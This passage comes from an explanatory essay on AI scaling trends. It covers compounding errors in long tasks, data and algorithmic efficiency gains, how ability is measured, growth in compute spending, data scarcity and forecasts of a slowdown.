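The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but the experiment shows that this can be false. Accuracy fell as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues looked for the reason by rewriting the models' earlier answers. When they made all the earlier answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as they inserted more, so earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely.

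Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the long text almost perfectly but were still misled by their earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were not misled, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the old answers from the text also helped. A better training method or a simple change to the harness could therefore fix a problem that remained in larger models.

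Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps at 80 per cent accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The models date from 2025, and the task is artificial, since a short program could do all the adding. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

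Their formula also assumes that a model never corrects itself. If a coding agent's tests catch nine out of ten mistakes, an agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right behaves like one that gets 99.9 per cent right, and can complete tasks ten times as long. The formula can therefore underestimate how long a task a model can complete when it corrects itself, but it overestimates this when mistakes lead to more mistakes.

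METR's figures suggest another problem. If errors were independent and equally likely, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. It is between a quarter and a tenth, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Steadier execution would help on the tasks with mixed results. The tasks it always failed probably require abilities it lacks, which is closer to the long-tail argument.

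### Better data and training recipes

Scores can also rise with no increase in size. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, but R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index and V3 scored 133.1. That 6.6-point difference is larger than the gain models without reasoning made in a year. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 130.8 in March 2025. Thirteen months later, Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 142.4. Size explains very little of the difference in either comparison, though neither holds compute constant, since reasoning models use more compute on each answer and a new model may be trained on more data.

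In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate improvements in data from improvements in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of text. They then trained small models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10^19 calculations for each. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because loss would not have been a fair measure across different training data.

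At the largest budget, the newer data improved performance as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two effects were nearly independent, and adding them together explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Their combined effect equalled that of about a 44-fold increase in compute, or nearly a doubling every year.

The data had changed a great deal. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were collecting text from the whole web and training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model.

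These numbers may not apply to commercial models. A budget of 10^19 calculations suits a model with about 300 million parameters, and Chinchilla's training took about 60,000 times as many. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well. They also point out that many new recipes mainly helped companies train larger models without running out of memory or having the training break down, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

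But testing such small models could also make the result understate the contribution of data. A model of 300 million parameters needs only about 6 billion tokens, so even the 2019 collection was large enough. A much larger model would have had to train on it many times. The choice of tests also affects the result, because the program that selects web pages may favour factual text that helps with multiple-choice questions.

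### How fast do methods improve?

Other research supports the view that small experiments can miss much of the progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and colleagues, the researchers tested many of the main innovations on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from published research brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

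Most of the missing progress came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage is small in a small model and large in a large one. If the old design's loss falls as *C*^(−*a*) and the new one's as *C*^(−*b*), the efficiency gain grows in proportion to

$$C^{\,b/a - 1}$$

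When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to large models, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold. The rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on scale. Patel and Han's experiment started in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, so it would not have captured the gain from that change at any model size.

Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. In about two years, they cut the time from 45 minutes to less than two minutes on the same hardware, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Some of the speedup came from performing the same calculations faster rather than needing fewer.

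| What the estimate covers | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, 2012–2023 | under 100 times | under 1.5 times |
| Small models, recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 44 times | 1.9 times |
| Large models, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | about 6,900 times | 2.2 times |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate, 2012–2023 | 22,000 times | 2.5 times |
| NanoGPT speedrun, from May 2024 | 33 times | nearly 6 times |

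All of these estimates leave out most of post-training, which contributed much of the progress after 2023.

METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that methods have recently been improving faster. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration, though compute was still growing and may well have contributed to the overall progress.

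Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI models in research caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version. They can't fully check the acceleration either. Mowshowitz notes that the case for sustained acceleration depends on unreleased models, and that the released models alone would also fit one sudden jump with Mythos.

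### Has progress sped up or slowed down?

Ability has no definite unit, unlike a car's speed or a model's loss. Whether progress has slowed therefore depends partly on the scale someone chooses to measure it.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February. The 50 per cent horizon rose by 7.1 hours, or 1.3 doublings, between the two models. Measured in hours, that is more than all earlier progress combined. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 scored 5 points higher than Opus 4.5, the same as the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro the previous year. The same step can look like an explosion or like ordinary progress, depending on the measure.

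Changing the scale used to measure ability can also remove diminishing returns. In the toy formula *S* = log₁₀ *C*, the score *S* has diminishing returns to compute *C*. But 10^*S* rises in proportion to compute and ranks models in the same order. We can't tell from test scores alone which is the true measure of ability.

The distances between models on Epoch AI's index depend on the curve it assumes between ability and test scores. With that curve, rising from 27 to 50 per cent on any test takes the same gain in ability as rising from 50 to 73. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Researchers have also added many tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning since 2024. Reasoning models are unusually good at these, so some of the acceleration since then may come from the choice of tests.

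The time a task takes a human isn't an even scale of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

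By METR's estimates, the longest horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with o1 over 21 months, mostly across the easy stretch. It then rose 18-fold in the next 14 months, across a harder stretch. If Fithian is right, METR's chart understates how much progress sped up, though the last of these measurements is the noisiest.

*The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), published in Marcus's newsletter, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects human time as a measure of difficulty. One task, writing software that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts almost 24 hours. A person may need that long because the problem is hard or because it involves many simple details, and these two kinds of task may differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

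The choice of measurement scale doesn't change how often an agent fails. For a company deciding what to delegate, the agent's failure rate on the company's own tasks and the cost of each failure are more useful than any general index. By METR's estimate, the early Mythos Preview would still fail about one in five tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

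## How long can the inputs keep growing?

AI companies have offset diminishing returns by using several times more compute every year. If that growth slows, progress from scale slows too.

Suppose that ability rises by one step for every tenfold increase in compute, as in the toy formula at the start. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, ability rises by log₁₀ *g* steps a year:

| Yearly growth in compute | Steps per year | Pace compared with fivefold growth |
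|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.70 | 100% |
| 4 times | 0.60 | 86% |
| 2.5 times | 0.40 | 57% |
| 2 times | 0.30 | 43% |
| 1.5 times | 0.18 | 25% |

If growth in compute fell from fivefold to twofold, progress would slow to less than half its old pace, even though each tenfold increase would still help as much as the last.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Better chips account for most of the difference, because the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023.

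The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies can increase their computing power faster than this only by taking a larger share of the supply.

The leading AI labs still have room to increase their compute faster than the world's total grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 per cent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. After that, their compute could grow hardly any faster than the total.

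Longer training runs have also increased compute, but Epoch AI expects this to end soon. The length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year and, on current trends, will reach nine months in about 2027. Runs longer than about nine months probably don't make economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies added chips faster.

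Once the leading companies have used up their room to grow, quadrupling their compute every year would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled every year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

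### Who pays for it?

So far, spending has grown faster than most people expected. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January.

They can no longer pay for this with the cash their businesses generate. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) cites a Reuters analysis of these four companies and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash, up 29 per cent, while their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion. If both kept growing at those rates for another year, spending would be about 1.6 times the cash generated.

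Lenders and shareholders therefore have to supply more of the money, and they are becoming choosier. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026) that Microsoft attracted about $115 billion in orders for a $25 billion bond. Meta planned to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares, including a combined $4 billion from the AI chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The rating agency S&P changed its outlook for Meta to negative.

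Forecasts for the next two years vary widely. The first three in the table come from Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026), the fourth from EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026), and the last two from a Chinese report by 文 (2026), *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*.

| Forecaster | Spending covered | 2027 | 2028 |
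|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | all AI-related | $1.4 trillion, nearly double | levels off |
| Goldman Sachs | largest cloud companies | $1.2 trillion, up 50% | |
| Entext | largest cloud companies | up about 25% | |
| TrendForce | nine American and Chinese cloud companies | over $1.5 trillion, up at least 57% | |
| Morgan Stanley | cloud companies | | up 12% |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | | down about 10% |

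Some of the money will pay for higher prices instead of more compute. TrendForce expects higher component prices to add to budgets in 2027, and the research firm Gartner expects expensive memory to raise server prices, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026).

Even if spending levelled off, companies would still add more compute each year than the year before, provided chips kept improving by 49 per cent a year for the same money. Starting from today's growth in chip sales, and assuming that old chips stay in use, the world's total compute would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year of level spending and 1.7-fold in the second, compared with roughly threefold in 2025. Progress from compute would slow a great deal, but the slowdown would be spread over several years.

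Whether investors keep paying depends on revenue. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter. But Gartner warned in October that AI revenue would not be enough to make all the planned investment profitable.

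### Power, memory and factories

Even a company with enough money has to wait for equipment. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, only about 3 per cent, because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

Limits on memory and grid connections may tighten. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), an Italian report on research by the rating agency Moody's, says buyers have already booked nearly all the memory for AI systems in 2027 and 2028. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, so several American projects plan to generate their own electricity. Moody's still expects data-centre capacity to keep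 expanding in 2027.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains how such waits could slow growth even if nothing runs out. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, since they don't know whether it will make money. They would rather pay for one stage, see what it earns and then decide on the next. But larger stages take longer to build:

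| What a company needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | almost none |
| Its own chips | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. If investors fund compute in tenfold stages, it can grow 3.2-fold a year when a stage takes two years, but only 1.8-fold a year when a stage takes four.

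This slowdown had not arrived by 2026. When Epoch AI made the argument, OpenAI's yearly spending on compute had risen from about $6 billion to $13 billion. OpenAI's president later testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished a data centre in 122 days, when the work would normally have taken a year or two. Epoch AI's forecast would be wrong if the leading companies' compute kept growing at its old rate through the next two tenfold increases.

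### How much human text is left?

Developers can't get much more human writing by spending more money. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that public human text amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They left out very poor-quality text and allowed for some repetition. They expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

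The date depends on how much text each training run needs. Under Hoffmann's rule for balancing model size and data, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, each year's training runs need about 2.2 times as much text as the previous year's.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, thinks the shortage will come sooner because many developers now use mixtures of experts, models that use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves compute, but making the best use of a given budget then takes more text. He estimates that a very sparse model might need 240 tokens for each parameter in use, whereas Hoffmann's rule gives about 20. The table applies both figures to his estimates of what the hardware of 2026 and 2028 would allow:

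| Training run | 20 tokens per parameter | 240 tokens per parameter in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, 4 × 10²⁷ calculations | about 115 trillion | about 400 trillion |
| 2028, 5 × 10²⁸ calculations | about 410 trillion | about 1,400 trillion |

For comparison, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. Nobody outside the companies has confirmed a run as large as Nesov's figure for 2026. The largest run Epoch AI lists, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. A shortage of text didn't stop OpenAI's loss on code from falling steeply in 2026. But by either rule, the largest runs of 2028 would probably need more text than people have published.

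### Reading the same text again

Developers can train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this is worth in 2023, and Lyu (2026) gives their formula in a set of lecture slides. If a model reads *D* tokens *K* times, it learns as much as it would from *D** new tokens:

$$D^* = D\left[1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(K-1)/R}\right)\right], \qquad R \approx 15.4$$

| Times the model reads the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
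|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 14 | 9.8 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| no limit | 16.4 times |

Repeating the training text a few times helps nearly as much as adding the same amount of new text, but no amount of repetition helps more than having about 16 times as much unique text.

Nesov suggests that the 2028 run might train on 100 trillion tokens 14 times, though he doubts this would work well. By the formula, that would be equivalent to about 980 trillion new tokens, out of the 1,400 trillion the run needs. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the part of the loss that comes from limited data would be about 14 per cent higher than with enough new text. If the model trained on the 100 trillion tokens only once, that part would be 2.6 times as high as with enough new text. Repetition could therefore prevent most of the increase in loss for one more generation of models, but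 more repetition after that would help little.

This calculation extrapolates the formula far beyond Muennighoff's datasets, which had less than a trillion tokens. Someone replying to Nesov argues that rereading very large collections may help less because they already repeat themselves. For example, a model learns much the same thing from each of ten thousand descriptions of churches. Lyu's slides present an opposing theoretical result, that larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times, but it applies to a much simpler kind of model.

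Better training methods could also get more out of the same text. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that only adding repetitions and parameters made models overfit, meaning they learned the quirks of their training text and did worse on new text. The researchers then strengthened weight decay, which keeps parameters small, to 30 times its usual level. Larger models then kept improving on a fixed amount of text, following a power law. More compute can therefore still help after the text runs out, though its returns also diminish.

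### Text written by models

Developers can also have models write new training text, known as synthetic data. The formulas for repeated text don't show how much this helps. For example, the law in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) treats every token as natural text.

A model that only imitates its training text can't supply facts missing from that text, and it may lose rare ones. Suppose a pattern appears in one document in a million and a model generates 100,000 documents. Even if it reproduces the pattern at the right rate, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the new documents contains it. A successor trained only on those documents would probably have no examples of it to learn from. Keeping the human text in the training data avoids this loss, but the synthetic text still adds no examples of the patterns it missed.

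Synthetic text is more useful when something outside the model checks it. If a model writes a thousand programs and a developer keeps the ten that pass their tests, the tests add information about which programs work. This method could provide a nearly unlimited supply of training data for mathematics and programming. Like reinforcement learning, it helps much less with work that is hard to check, so a shortage of human text would probably slow progress on that work first.

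### Forecasts of a slowdown

In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thinks companies can still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matches pretraining compute, and perhaps tenfold again after that. After those increases, he expects further scaling to matter perhaps half as much as before. He also expects tests to understate the slowdown, because companies train hardest on the checkable skills that tests measure.

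Ord's forecast would be wrong if AI abilities kept rising at their recent pace through 2027 and 2028, including on work that is hard to check, without a steep rise in the cost of each task. But he allows that new ideas could restart scaling, so a sceptic could attribute any continued progress to such an idea. That makes the forecast hard to refute unless people agree beforehand on what would count as one.

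Nesov estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, while their cost grew 2.35-fold a year. If cost kept growing at that rate, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, growth in computing power would fall to the rate at which chips improve, which he put at 1.4-fold a year. Computing power would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49-fold a year for chip improvement, it would take 19 years instead of 22.

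The rise in spending since then makes Nesov's $140 billion system look easier to afford, because it would cost less than a fifth of what four companies together planned to spend in 2026. The rise makes less difference for the $770 billion system, which would cost more than their entire planned spending that year. Nesov would be wrong if the largest training systems were still growing more than threefold each year after 2029, or if AI abilities kept improving at the same pace without that growth.

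A slowdown in compute might take a while to show. One reply to Nesov says that companies need time to learn how to use a much larger system, and predicts that a slowdown in 2029 would not be obvious until 2031 or 2032. A financial crash might also do less damage than people expect. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects that models in 2031 will use 200 to 400 times as much compute as models did when it was written, and estimates that a bursting bubble could cut this by up to a factor of three. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, falling from 300-fold to 100-fold would reduce the expected gain by about a fifth.

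### Can better methods make up the difference?

A more efficient training method has much the same effect as extra compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a forum post, assumes that each year methods become three times as efficient and hardware improves 1.4-fold. Together, these gains would have the same effect as multiplying compute by 4.2 each year, or by ten about every 1.6 years, even if AI's share of the economy stopped growing.

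The post predicts that immense progress will continue on this basis, but its own figures imply a large slowdown. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods still become three times as efficient, combined growth is 15-fold a year, or tenfold every ten months. Progress would fall to about 53 per cent of its current pace. To prevent this, the efficiency of methods would have to grow about tenfold a year instead of threefold, roughly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

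AI-assisted research might achieve that. METR found a speed-up of about that size in Anthropic's overall progress and attributed most of it to the company's use of its own models. But compute was still growing quickly at the time, and researchers need compute to test their ideas. If they had fewer chips than they had counted on, they would have to run fewer or smaller experiments. According to a low-confidence guess in the same reply to Nesov, if companies stopped adding compute and staff, methods would be improving at half the pace within two or three years.

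Some people expect better methods to replace compute. They would be right if a company whose compute grew only 1.5-fold a year kept improving its models as fast as before, and wrong if efficiency gains shrank soon after compute growth slowed. Nobody has observed either outcome yet, because every leading company has been adding compute quickly for as long as AI systems have been useful for research.
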